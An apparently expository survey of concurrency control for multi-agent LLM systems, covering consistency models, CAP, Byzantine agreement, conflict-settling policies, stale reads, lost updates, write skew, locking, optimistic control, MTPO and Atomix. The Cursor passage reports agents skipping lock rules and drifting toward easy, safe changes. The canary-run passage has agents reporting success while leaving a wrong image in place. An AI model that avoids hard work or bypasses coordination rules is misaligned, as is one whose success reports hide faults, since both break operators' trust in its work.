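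Sequentially consistent storage is still possible without consensus. *On Composition and Implementation of Sequential Consistency* (Perrin, Petrolia and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that works as long as fewer than half the processes crash. Each process has one item that only it can write and everyone can read. When the processes can't agree on which of two writes to different items came first, they make both visible at the same moment, so no read can fall between them. Writes return immediately, and a read has to wait only if it comes right after a write by the same process. With n processes, each write takes up to n² messages, so ten processes need up to 100 messages per write.

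Agents could run the two-flag protocol on this storage, since each agent writes only its own flag. They could not build a tool that always gives a contested job to exactly one agent, because they could then use it to settle a vote by adopting the winner's proposal. Gilbert and Lynch add that many deployed applications have more in common with consensus than with simple storage.

Real systems avoid the theorem's limit by making assumptions about timing. Fischer and colleagues said that their result calls for more realistic assumptions and does not make the problem unsolvable in practice. Gilbert and Lynch explain that most practical protocols assume the network will eventually deliver messages promptly for long enough to reach consensus, which is then possible if fewer than half the servers crash. Tolerating f crashes requires prompt delivery for f + 2 rounds of messages, so two crashes with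 100-millisecond rounds require 400 milliseconds. Until the network recovers, the servers may fail to decide, but they never decide on two different orders.

### When the network splits

According to the CAP theorem, which grew out of a conjecture by Eric Brewer in 2000, no service can both stay consistent and answer every request if the network can lose messages. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Partition tolerance is the ability to keep working when a fault divides the network into groups that can't communicate.

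Gilbert and Lynch prove this for a single stored value that must be linearizable. Suppose servers 1 and 2 lose contact, and then a client writes a value at server 1. When a client later asks server 2 for the value, server 2 has no information about the write, so it must either risk a wrong answer or never reply.

This argument doesn't apply directly to sequential consistency, which allows server 2 to return the old value because the read may come before the write in the order. One stored value can stay sequentially consistent on both sides of a split. Each server stamps new writes with a logical clock, keeps the value with the highest stamp and answers from its own copy. A valid order sorts all the writes by stamp and puts each read after the write whose value it returned. This works for a split of any finite length.

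This no longer works with two stored values. If agents on opposite sides run the two-flag protocol and every call must return, both agents read 0. The two flags together are then not sequentially consistent, even though each flag is on its own. Even a single job queue has this problem. If one job is left and agents on both sides ask for it, each side must hand it out because it has no record of the other side doing so.

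The CAP theorem extends to sequential consistency for almost anything that agents would want to share. As a result, according to Jepsen, some or all nodes can't make progress during a network partition.

Kleppmann prefers to treat a partition as a very long delay. (A service that replies after a week still satisfies the theorem's definition of availability.) If the network is down for an hour, d is an hour, and the worst-case times for a read and a write must add up to at least an hour. In the fast-read algorithm, agents on both sides could keep reading their local copies, which would grow older, but their writes would wait until the network was repaired. Causal consistency is the strongest of the common guarantees under which no operation waits for the network.

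A system based on consensus can stay available to some of its users when the network splits. Decentralized Thoughts (2023) explains that with a protocol such as Paxos, the side that still has a majority of the servers keeps working. If the servers split evenly, neither side can continue safely. To an agent on a side without a majority, a blocked write looks like any other timeout, so a retry needs the same precautions.

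### When a server lies

Consensus protocols designed to handle crashes assume that a server either follows the rules or stops. If companies that don't fully trust each other run the servers together, one company's server might send conflicting messages to the others. Byzantine agreement protocols let the honest servers agree even when this happens.

Protocols that tolerate dishonest servers need more servers than protocols that tolerate only crashes. Suppose one of three servers is dishonest. Two confirmations must be enough for a decision, because the third server may never reply. The dishonest server can then confirm "agent 1 first" to one honest server and "agent 2 first" to the other, so each honest server, counting its own confirmation, has two for a different order. With four servers, a decision can require three confirmations. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, and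 at least one of those is honest and confirms only one order, so the two orders cannot both be decided. In general, tolerating f dishonest servers requires 3f + 1 servers in total. According to Decentralized Thoughts, a Byzantine protocol such as PBFT can continue during a partition only on a side with more than two-thirds of the servers.

Byzantine agreement ensures only that honest servers have the same list. It doesn't stop an agent from submitting a false claim, or a leader from putting a friend's request ahead of a rival's.

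### Who goes first

If two agents request the last seat on a flight, sequential consistency allows either to get it. The mechanism that produces the order determines which one does.

A gateway or leader that serves requests as they arrive favours fast agents. Models' reasoning times differ by seconds or minutes, while network delays differ by only a fraction of a second. If two agents start trying to book the same seat at the same time, and one model takes four seconds to respond while the other takes nine, the first will nearly always get it. Rewarding speed in this way also gives people a reason to use agents that check less before acting.

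Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds ran into a similar problem earlier. In many simulators, all the agents choose a move at the same time and the program processes the moves in a loop. If two agents want the same cell, the one first in the loop may get it every time, and can look more skilled than it is. The 2021 paper on PettingZoo, a library of such simulators, discusses this bias, as *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mentions. PettingZoo's basic interface has agents act one after another, which makes the order explicit, although somebody still has to choose it.

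### Six agents at a doorway

Chen and colleagues tested five ways of settling such conflicts on a grid. At each step, all agents see the same frozen state and propose a move to a neighbouring cell. The policies differ in what happens when several agents want the same one:

- **Joint rejection:** none of them gets it.
- **Sequential:** the program processes the moves one by one in the order of its list, updating the grid each time.
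- **Fixed ID:** the same ranking of agents decides every time.
- **Random tickets:** a new random ranking decides each time.
- **Rotating slots:** the ranking shifts by one place at each step.

The first experiment measured how much the order of the list matters. It tested eight arrangements of six agents with all 720 list orders and all five policies, for 28,800 trials. With the rankings held fixed, list order changed where the agents ended up only under the sequential policy. Under that policy, there were four possible results when agents competed for a cell. There were six when they stood in a line and each wanted to move into the cell ahead, because an agent can move only if the one in front has already gone.

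A second experiment, with 2,160 longer runs, measured how many agents reached their goals within 24 steps. In one of the tasks, six agents had to pass through a single doorway:

| Policy | Agents that reached their goal | Agents blocked at least eight times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| Sequential | 89.58% | 4.17% |
| Fixed ID | 91.67% | 7.64% |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 6.94% |
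| Rotating slots | 88.89% | 8.33% |

Joint rejection and random tickets differed by 59 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 50 to 68. In another task, four agents had to visit a shared centre and return home. None finished under joint rejection, but all four finished under each of the other policies.

Joint rejection is impartial and doesn't depend on the order of the list, but its result doesn't match any one-at-a-time order. If a move into a free cell succeeds, whichever agent moved first would have got through the door, so a sequentially consistent grid with that rule would have to pick a winner. Similarly, when agents competed for places at a shared object, joint rejection let nobody in, while the sequential policy filled the available places.

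The policies that pick a winner did about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer one for efficiency. They differ more in who benefits. Fixed ID had the highest completion rate at the doorway, but it favours the same agents in every conflict. Random tickets give everyone an equal chance in each draw, although some agents still had long waits. None of the policies always found the best combination of moves. In 120 random situations, at most 495 moves were possible. Random tickets allowed 488, joint rejection 465 and the sequential policy 451.

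Most of this evidence comes from scripted agents that follow the shortest path and keep trying. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 recorded runs with language models, but no two agents made valid requests for the same cell in the 971 usable steps (of 1,080), so all five policies gave identical results. Their live tests with competing models ended early, one after a single contested step, so there is still no balanced comparison of the policies with language-model agents. Such agents might agree to take turns at the door, which would make joint rejection less harmful, or they might give up after a few refusals.

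### Fair orders and voting cycles

The choice of order can also be worth money. On a blockchain, whoever arranges the transactions may see a large pending purchase and put their own ahead of it, before the price rises. The operator of a shared gateway through which agents trade or book would have the same opportunity. No one could tell from the results alone that the operator had done this, because either order is valid.

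Blockchain researchers have proposed rules of order-fairness to limit this power. In a simple version, if most servers received request x before request y, then x must come first in the final order. But majorities can contradict each other. Suppose that three servers receive three requests in different orders:

| Server | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
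| 3 | z | x | y |

Two of the three servers received request x before y, two received y before z, and two received z before x. No single order matches all three majorities, even though every server is honest. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. A weaker rule treats the requests in such a cycle as one batch that arrived together. If all three are claims on the same job, the servers still need another way to choose a winner, such as drawing lots.

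## Is it enough to put single actions in order?

Putting every tool call in one agreed order does not stop agents from spoiling each other's work. In the earlier seat count example, the order was valid, but one of the two reservations disappeared. Agents can also cause this kind of failure without writing to the same item.

### The canary run

Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. Each program has a "deployment", a record that names the packaged software, or image, it should use. A faulty update had given several deployments the wrong image, and agent A had to find and repair all of them. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of a service called geo, a second copy that would later receive a small share of live traffic. To do this, B had to read geo's current image and create a deployment called geo-canary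 with the same image.

| Time | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments | A finds the wrong image on geo and two others |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B gets the wrong image |
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary | The canary has the wrong image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments it found | geo has the right image, but the canary does not |

Both agents reported success. No alarm went off, because the canary had no running copies yet and would do no harm until it received traffic.

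According to Lyu and colleagues, every read returned the value that was current at that moment. In their model, each call also takes effect as a single step, in order of execution time. The order in the table therefore accounts for every result and keeps each agent's calls in sequence, so the run is sequentially consistent and also linearizable. This is an inference from the model, since they did not test the cluster for either property, and on a real cluster one command can trigger further changes in the background.

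The run is not serializable. If A had done its whole task first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it along with the other three. Either way, the canary would have ended up with the right image. The reads alone also rule out both orders. A's list did not include the canary, so A would have to come before B, but B read the wrong image, so B would have to come before A.

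The two agents never wrote to the same object, because A changed existing deployments and B created a new one. Anthropic's advice to give each agent different files to edit would not have prevented this failure, because it came from what the agents read.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems right for the four steps in the table. But A also ran a closing check that listed the canary, and decided the canary was outside the incident. A more thorough agent might have repaired it then.

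They tested ten pairs of tasks, ten times each, and without coordination only 13% of the trials ended correctly. They took the first task in each pair from an existing benchmark and wrote the second to conflict with it, so the 13% is a success rate for conflicting tasks and doesn't show how often tasks conflict.

### Stale reads, lost updates and write skew

A *stale read* is a value that an agent still relies on after another agent has changed it. In Khan's example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts preparing a flight booking. While it generates the request, the traveller moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent then books a flight for the 14th.

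That outcome is bad, but it has a valid serial order, with the booking first and the date change second. Running the two tasks one at a time could also have left the traveller with the wrong flight, unless the agent that changed the date checked for existing bookings. A stale read breaks serializability only if something else in the run requires the opposite order.

The seat count example was a *lost update*, in which two agents work from the same version of an item and the second write overwrites the first. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in code. One agent speeds up a function in a file while another fixes a bug in a different function. Each writes back the whole file, so whichever agent saves last removes the other's work.

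*S-Bus* uses only version numbers to define a similar fault, in which two agents read version v and both commit changes based on it. An earlier draft instead required the final state to be outside every valid route to the goal. Reviewers objected that this was circular, because there is no agreed way to tell which routes are valid when the shared state is ordinary text.

In *write skew*, two agents read overlapping data and then write to different items, and the two writes together break a rule that each agent had checked. Suppose at least one of two servers must stay on. Agents A and B each check that both servers are running. Then A shuts down server 1 for maintenance, and B does the same with server 2. Each read was correct at the time, and neither agent overwrote the other's work, but both servers are now off. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the second would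 have found only one server running and left it on.

Checking that an item hasn't changed before writing to it catches a lost update but not write skew, because in write skew nobody else has changed the item the agent is about to write.

The canary run has the same structure as the two servers. A read the list of deployments and changed geo, while B read geo and added to the list. The main example in Yang and colleagues' paper can have this structure too. One agent reads a file and writes a program that calls a function in it, while another agent renames the function. They correctly call this a stale read. But if, before the new program existed, the second agent had also searched for programs that use the function, neither serial order would leave a broken call.

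### Khan's catalogue

Three of the five kinds of interference that Khan describes can happen even when every call takes effect immediately and in order:

- Stale generation: an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then commits work based on the old value.
- Phantom tool: an agent plans to use a tool, but someone removes the tool before the agent commits.
- Causal cascade: an agent builds on work that the system later cancels, and the agent's own result stays in place.

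The other two are the reordered effects seen in the LangGraph tests and split view, where agents read different values from different copies.

Stale generation has an exact definition. Let operation i read an item and operation j, by another agent, write to it. The work in i is stale if

- read time of i < write time of j < write time of i, and
- the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote.

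To see how often this occurs, Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workloads, using GPT-4o.

| Workload | Arrangement | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | A planner writes a plan, then an executor reads it and writes a result | 1% |
| Triage | A reporter writes a ticket, a triager sets its priority, and an engineer reads both and writes a resolution | 35% |
| Edit and review | An editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes to it | 100% |

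Khan designed the first workload to suppress stale generation and the last to guarantee it, and warns against treating any of the three figures as a rate for real systems. The figures mainly show that stale generation depends far more on how the work is arranged than on chance.

They also don't measure how often runs were non-serializable. In the engineer's stale reads that Khan examined, the engineer read the priority before the triager filled it in. Taken alone, such a read fits a serial order in which the engineer works before the triager, which is valid but not what the designer wanted. Serializability allows any order of tasks, so a pipeline that must run in a particular sequence needs a separate ordering rule.

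A second study by Khan used six scenarios that were modelled on published templates for agent frameworks and were not designed to cause conflicts. Five of them had no shared item that agents could change, and stale generation never occurred across their 500 sessions. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions.

Not all of these cases matter. In one that Khan reports, the executor read an instruction to plan and carry out the organisation of a file storage system, and the planner then changed it to say "continue" doing so. An executor working from the old text would probably do much the same thing. In the edit-and-review sessions, the editors' stale reads never affected their decisions.

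How often causal cascades occur depends on how often agents retract work. Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models, in which a planner wrote a plan, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor decided whether to retract the plan. Claude Haiku 4.5 never retracted a plan, GPT-4o mini retracted 15.5% of them, and Llama 3.2 retracted 44.5%. In all 120 sessions with a retraction, a system without safeguards kept the executor's result even though the plan behind it had been retracted. The retraction rates are the main finding, because the design guaranteed this outcome by having the executor always read the plan first.

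### Lost updates in released software

Khan also reproduced a bug from deer-flow, a widely used agent application by ByteDance. In May 2026 a user reported that the to-do list appeared while the agents were working and vanished when the run finished. Deer-flow is built on LangGraph, which by default keeps only the last value written to a shared field. A later step returned an empty to-do field, which replaced the list that earlier steps had built. With a rule for merging updates, both of the test's to-do items remained. The rule then conflicted with another component that declared the same field differently, and removing the rule brought the bug back.

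Khan classes this as a silent lost update. It is weak evidence about concurrency, however, because the step that erased the list ran after the steps that built it, so running every step one at a time would have produced the same loss.

A test of Letta, a system that lets several agents share a block of memory, gives a clearer case. Khan asked four agents at the same time to read a shared plan and add their next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, leaving an average of one per round. Letta's documentation warns that simultaneous edits can lose updates and recommends that each agent write to its own section.

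LangGraph does detect one kind of conflict. If two parallel steps write to the same field without a merging rule, the run stops with an error. Khan found issues or code submissions that mention this error in 34 repositories outside the LangGraph project, so developers do run into such conflicts, but silent losses leave no message to search for.

### Are "coordination" failures really concurrency failures?

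Yang and colleagues argue that many failures researchers blame on poor communication or coordination are failures of concurrency control. They reason that conflicts that would be rare in a database can become common among agents because of the long pauses between an agent's calls. Each agent may act sensibly and the combined result may still be broken. Better communication would not reliably help, because a message can also arrive too late. In one of their examples, agent A broadcasts a plan and agent B sends a correction, but agent C has already started on the original plan.

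They limit the claim to agents that can change shared data. They also argue that more capable models won't solve the problem, because conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows. The canary run partly supports this, since neither agent could have known that its information was about to go out of date.

Their best quantitative evidence comes from CAID, a system for teams of coding agents. Yang and colleagues report that a team scored 63.3% when each agent had a separate working copy and 55.5% when they all shared one, while a single agent scored 57.2%. So adding agents helped only when each had its own copy. CAID also checks the work when it merges the copies, which may account for some of the gain.

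They also reinterpret other researchers' failure counts, including one from MAST, the taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025). Its category "inter-agent misalignment" accounted for 36.9% of failures in 210 recorded runs and 32.3% in a larger set of 1,642. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to "stale reads, inconsistent state". Lyu and colleagues say the category includes agents that act on the same resource unaware of each other.

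None of MAST's 14 failure modes is defined as a concurrency fault. The most common failure in its inter-agent misalignment category, at 13.2% of failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Cemri and Pan blame weak "theory of mind", meaning agents have a poor grasp of what other agents know and intend. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built on MAST's failures, takes the same view and adds that agents often fail to combine information even after exchanging it successfully.

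Khan checked this more directly by running a stale-generation detector on MAST's published records. It found no cases in 600 runs, which puts the rate for such runs below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Some sharing was possible, since *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes MAST's systems as having a common orchestrator and workspace. But few of the runs Khan examined had an item that one agent read and another later changed.

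Khan's software could convert only 600 of the 1,242 published runs. It looked for stale values in tool calls, so it could have missed a correction that reached an agent too late. Still, its results don't support treating the whole 36.9% as concurrency failures.

Yang and colleagues do the same with Silo-Bench, another set of tests. They interpret premature submissions, 37.2% of its failures, as the result of missing synchronisation barriers (points where agents wait for each other). They interpret failures to reach consensus, another 29.9%, as the result of conflicting states. A barrier might well stop an agent from submitting too early, but a serial order might not, because the early submission could come first in that order.

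Rerunning the failed tasks with agents that take strict turns would help settle the question. Failures that occur only when calls interleave would disappear, while those caused by misunderstandings would mostly remain. Yang and colleagues call for benchmarks that vary how much agents compete for the same data, because an overall success rate can't separate the two causes.

### How often deployed agents collide

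The best independent evidence comes from GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a repository. Xu and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 2,807 repositories and found that 40.2% had pull requests by coding agents that were open at the same time. These overlapping requests made up 79.4% of all agent pull requests, so agents very often work alongside other agents' unfinished changes.

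Only 0.5% of the overlapping pairs involved two different coding products, but 41.7% of those pairs had conflicting text, a significantly higher rate than for pairs from one product. Most of the conflicted files were source code. Nearly 42% of the conflicts were structural, such as one agent deleting a file that the other had modified.

*AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging agents' pull requests and found conflicts in 27.67% of them. Some of these conflicts may have been with changes made by people rather than by other agents.

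Neither study measures how often agents spoil each other's work. Git catches merge conflicts, usually before they do any damage, and someone can still resolve them. Git would report no conflict over the renamed function if the two agents had edited different files, and the canary was never in a repository that git could check. There is no comparable count of such silent failures in deployed systems, and Khan describes finding them in production records as a research question in itself.

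## Can whole tasks be made to appear one after another?

Software can make agents' overlapping tasks turn out as if they had run one after another, a property called serializability. The standard database methods for this still give correct results with agents, but they are barely faster than running the tasks one by one when tasks conflict. A 2026 protocol saves much more time by having agents repair their own work, so its guarantee depends on how well the agents judge what needs repair.

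### Precedence graphs

A precedence graph is the usual test for serializability. Draw a point for each task, and draw an arrow from task S to task T if

- an operation of S came before an operation of T,
- both operations used the same item, and
- at least one of the two was a write.

Each arrow marks a pair of operations whose order matters. If the arrows form no cycle, the tasks can be ordered so that every arrow points from an earlier task to a later one. Running the tasks one by one in that order gives every read the same result as in the original run and leaves the same final state, so the original run is serializable.

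In the canary run, the arrows form a cycle. One goes from A to B because A listed the deployments before B added one, and another goes from B to A because B read geo's image before A repaired it.

A few serializable runs fail this test. Suppose agent 1 reads a shop's status, agent 2 sets it to "busy", agent 1 sets it to "open", and agent 3 sets it to "closed". Agent 2's write comes between agent 1's read and write, so arrows lead both ways between the two agents. Yet running agents 1, 2 and 3 in turn would give agent 1 the same reading and also leave the shop "closed". Database systems use the stricter test because looking for a cycle is much easier than trying every order of the tasks.

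### Two-phase locking

The first standard method prevents cycles by making tasks wait:

1. Before reading an item, a task takes a shared lock on it. Several tasks can hold shared locks on the same item.
2. Before writing an item, a task takes an exclusive lock, which it can get only if no other task holds a lock on that item.
3. If a task can't get a lock, it waits.
4. A task keeps all its locks until it finishes.

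If an arrow leads from S to T, T got its lock on the shared item only after S had finished and released its own. S therefore finished before T. The arrows can't form a cycle, because some task would then have finished before itself.

The locks have to cover lists as well as single items. A lock on the list of deployments would have stopped B from adding the canary while A was still working from that list.

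Locking can also stop tasks from making progress. In the seat count example, both agents read the count and hold shared locks on it. Each then needs an exclusive lock to write the new number, but can't get one until the other releases its shared lock. To end this deadlock, the system has to pick one task, undo its writes and restart it.

### Optimistic control

The other standard method lets tasks run freely and checks for conflicts at the end:

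1. The system records everything a task reads.
2. It keeps the task's writes in a private buffer.
3. When the task finishes, the system checks whether anyone has changed an item since the task read it.
4. If nobody has, the system publishes all the writes in one step. Otherwise it discards them and the task starts again.

A task that passes the check could have done all its reading and writing at the moment of the check with the same results, so the order in which tasks pass is a valid serial order. Because the check covers everything the task read, it catches write skew as well as lost updates.

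### Why long reasoning makes both methods expensive

Database transactions are so short that waiting for one or repeating it takes little time. But an agent may hold its locks through minutes of reasoning, and if a check fails, that reasoning is wasted.

Lyu and colleagues add that agents read very widely. An agent may search a whole repository before changing one file, so the system has to lock or check every file in it. If another agent then adds one line to a log, it causes a conflict, even if the line is unrelated to the first agent's work.

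Optimistic control also needs somewhere to keep unpublished writes. An agent repairing a live cluster can't hold its writes back, because it has to apply a change to see whether the change worked. Locking doesn't need a buffer, but it must be able to undo the writes of a task that it restarts after a deadlock.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI agents, tried both approaches on large projects. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents that claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some forgot to release it, and others changed the file without taking it. Software that handles locks for the agents would prevent those mistakes, but the agents would still have to wait.

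Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a write if the state had changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Lin blamed the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard parts. Cursor moved to a design in which some agents plan and others carry out the plans.

### Why it isn't enough to notify everyone

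Unlike an ordinary database transaction, an agent that learns a value has changed can work out whether the change matters and redo only the affected steps. This suggests a simple scheme in which every write takes effect immediately and the system notifies every agent that has used the changed item.

Lyu and colleagues show that this scheme may never finish. Suppose two numbers, x and y, both start at 16. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. If A goes first, x ends at 8 and y at 4. If B goes first, x ends at 4 and y at 8.

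If the agents work at the same time, each reads 16 and writes 8. A then gets a notification that y is now 8, so it changes x to 4. B gets a notification that x is now 8, so it changes y to 4. These changes cause two more notifications, and the numbers keep halving forever, although each agent responds correctly every time.

The scheme fails because neither agent comes first. Each change by one agent gives the other a reason to change its own work.

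### Ranks fixed at launch

MTPO, a protocol by Lyu and colleagues, fixes the serial order before the agents start. Each agent gets a rank at launch, and the final result must match the result of running the tasks one at a time in rank order. MTPO uses four rules to achieve this.

1. **Filtered reads.** An agent sees its own writes and those of lower-ranked agents, but not those of higher-ranked agents.
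2. **Writes in place.** Each write takes effect immediately. The system also keeps a list of the writes to each item, sorted by rank.
3. **One-way notifications.** If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the higher-ranked agent gets the new value and repairs its work. Notifications never go the other way.
4. **Undo.** If writes arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes the higher-ranked ones, applies the late one, and then applies the others again.

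In the halving example, suppose A has rank 1 and B has rank 2. A sets x to 8 and stops. It gets no notification about y, and if it reads y again, it still gets 16. B started from the old x and set y to 8. It gets one notification that x is now 8, changes y to 4 and stops. The result is the same as running A and then B.

Some late writes don't need an undo. Suppose B sets a configuration key to "blue", and A, which has a lower rank, then sets it to "red". In rank order B's write comes last, so the key should stay "blue". The system adds A's write to the list without applying it.

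Filtered reads are harder to provide because the current value may already include a higher-ranked agent's change. For files and simple records, the system saves a copy after each write and reads from the right copy. It can't copy a set of running programs, but it can record what a listing of them would have returned after each write. For an arbitrary database query, it has to undo the higher-ranked writes, run the query, and notify the agents whose writes it undid.

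### Undoing actions and holding those that can't be undone

A write often destroys the information needed to reverse it. For example, the command that deletes a database does not contain the data needed to restore it. Each tool in MTPO therefore has three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal will need, such as a copy of the database. The second makes the change, and the third can undo it.

No tool can reverse an email or a completed payment. The system rejects such an action until every lower-ranked agent has committed, then notifies the agent that attempted it that it may go ahead. By then, no lower-ranked agent can change the information the payment depends on.

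The wait could be long. An agent with rank 10 has to wait for nine other tasks before it can pay anyone, even if those tasks have nothing to do with the payment. Operators can reduce the delay by giving low ranks to agents that will need to pay or send email.

Ranks also determine which agent gets a contested item. A higher-ranked agent may reserve the last seat on a flight and then lose it when a lower-ranked agent asks for it, so a reservation isn't final until all lower-ranked agents have finished. Until then, people outside the system can see changes that the system later undoes.

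### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues make three assumptions about agents:

- An agent that runs alone from a suitable starting state finishes its task correctly. The tasks must also make sense in whatever order they run.
- Every action goes through a registered tool that declares what it reads and writes, and the agent takes in each notification before it acts again.
- An agent that gets a notification correctly judges whether the change matters, and redoes exactly the steps that depended on the old value.

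The proof compares the real run with an imaginary one. In the imaginary run, every read and write happens once, at its agent's place in the rank order, and every read returns the final value for that place.

The two runs leave the same state because the system has undone and reapplied any writes that arrived in the wrong order. The agents also behave the same way in both. An agent that first read an old value has repaired its work, so its remaining actions are those it would have taken had it read the right value from the start. In the imaginary run, every arrow in the precedence graph leads from a lower rank to a higher one, so the graph has no cycle and the run is serializable.

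The ranks also rule out endless notifications. The lowest-ranked agent never gets one, so it finishes. After that, the second agent gets no more notifications, so it finishes too, and the same reasoning applies to each agent in turn.

The third assumption matters most because MTPO guarantees a serial result only if a language model makes the right decision after each notification, whereas locking guarantees one whatever the agents do.

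The second assumption is also hard to meet, because agents often work through a shell that can change almost anything. Lyu and colleagues therefore have a separate agent build tools on request. Over 71 cluster-management tasks, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and all 12 had a working way to undo them. Agents using these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents using a plain shell, mainly because they got ideas about what to check from the list of tools. But this approach relies on a language model to write the declarations, and if it leaves out an item, the system won't send notifications about that item.

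### How the methods compare in practice

Lyu and colleagues ran their ten pairs of conflicting tasks under five methods, ten times each, using one small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Five pairs involved office work such as email and calendars, and five involved repairing a live cluster. A trial counted as correct if its final state matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

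| Method | Speed (one at a time = 1) | Tokens (one at a time = 1) | Interruptions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | None |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Substantially more than 1 | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts |
| MTPO | 1.4 | 1.15 | Notifications only |

Without coordination, the agents were correct 13% of the time. Locking and optimistic control were correct far more often, but locking was barely faster than running the agents one at a time, and optimistic control was slower. MTPO kept most of the speed, and its success rate was about 5% below that of running the agents one at a time. In five of its 100 trials, an agent received a notification and wrongly decided that it didn't matter.

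On the canary tasks, running one agent after the other took 50.2 seconds. With locking, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the whole run took 53.1 seconds. Optimistic control discarded about 32 seconds of B's work and took 63.7 seconds. With MTPO, B got a notification when A repaired geo. B then corrected the canary's image with one call, and the run finished in 32.8 seconds.

These workloads suit MTPO because the tasks always conflicted and a small repair could often resolve the conflict. If tasks rarely conflicted, locking and optimistic control would lose less time. Tests with two agents are also weak evidence about larger teams, where one late write could force the system to undo and reapply the work of many higher-ranked agents.

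### Why Khan found much lower costs

Khan measured similar methods and found that they added fairly little overhead. One was snapshot isolation, a form of optimistic control. Khan's version checked an operation's reads only if the operation also wrote something. It used about 8% more tokens on the plan-and-execute workload, the only one where comparing matched sessions detected any overhead. In the triage workload, 3% of sessions still had stale generation, because some agents passed on what they had read without writing anything.

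On the triage workload, locking cost 1.6 times as much as no control with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It added almost nothing to the cost of the other two workloads. Khan had expected the cost of discarded model output to be crippling, but concluded that it was not for these workloads.

The two studies differ mainly in how much work an agent loses to a conflict. Khan's sessions used simulated tools and usually lasted only seconds, and a conflict wasted one piece of generated text. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, a conflict could make an agent restart a task with many calls.

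Both of Khan's methods also dropped the reviewer's change in every session of the edit-and-review workload. This kept the cost down, but a user who wanted the review would have had to pay for another attempt.

In a further experiment, Khan had up to 16 agents compete for the same items, repeated the rejected work and counted the tokens. Token use rose by about 108% multiplied by the share of attempts that failed. If one attempt in ten fails, the agents use about 11% more tokens, and if nine in ten fail, they use almost twice as many. Optimistic control therefore adds many tokens only when conflicts are common, which helps reconcile the two studies' results.

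To choose a method, an operator needs to know how often tasks conflict and how much work each conflict loses. Yang and colleagues point out that splitting work into smaller transactions reduces that loss, but adds overhead and protects less of the task at once.

### Compensation and held actions

Other systems for agents guarantee less than serializability of whole tasks. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses sagas, a database method for long jobs in which each step has a compensating step that reverses its effect. For example, if a flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and rental car already booked for the trip.

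Sagas help when a job fails halfway, but they don't isolate the job from other agents while it runs. Another agent may see the hotel booking and plan a meeting around it before the booking is cancelled. Lyu and colleagues note that SagaLLM has no mechanism that makes several agents' work serializable.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, add a way to wait before making an action permanent. Their system, also called Atomix, numbers each transaction and handles it in four steps:

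1. While the agent works, the system records what it reads and what it may change.
2. When all its calls have returned, the system seals the transaction, so that nothing more can join it.
3. The system waits until every transaction with a lower number that touches the same items has finished.
4. If what the agent read is still current, the transaction commits. Otherwise the system cancels it and reverses what it can.

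Atomix makes reversible changes immediately, so an agent booking travel gets a real hotel confirmation. It holds emails and payments until the transaction commits. If the agent tries to send an email before that, it gets a reply that the email is queued, and it must not assume that the email has been sent.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a real mail and webhook service. They cancelled transactions for five reasons, such as a failed tool or a stale read, and counted the messages that went out anyway.

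| Method | Messages sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensation, as in sagas | 400 |
| Replaying from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages it was supposed to send. The last row of the table shows how much depends on correct labels. Atomix can also leave a transaction half finished if it contains two irreversible actions. For example, if an email goes out and a payment then fails, nothing can restore the earlier state.

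In another test, four agents cancelled or changed the same customer orders. Locking each call separately left 4.91 conflicts per run, almost as many as the 4.97 with no locks, because an agent released its lock between reading an order and changing it. Atomix and locks held for the whole job both prevented all conflicts, but the whole-job locks made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

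An Atomix transaction usually covers one phase of a task. If an agent reads a price in one phase and pays in the next, Atomix rechecks the price only if the payment phase also records the price as read. Its guarantee is therefore narrower than MTPO's, but it doesn't rely on agents to judge which changes matter. A payment also waits only for earlier work on the same items.

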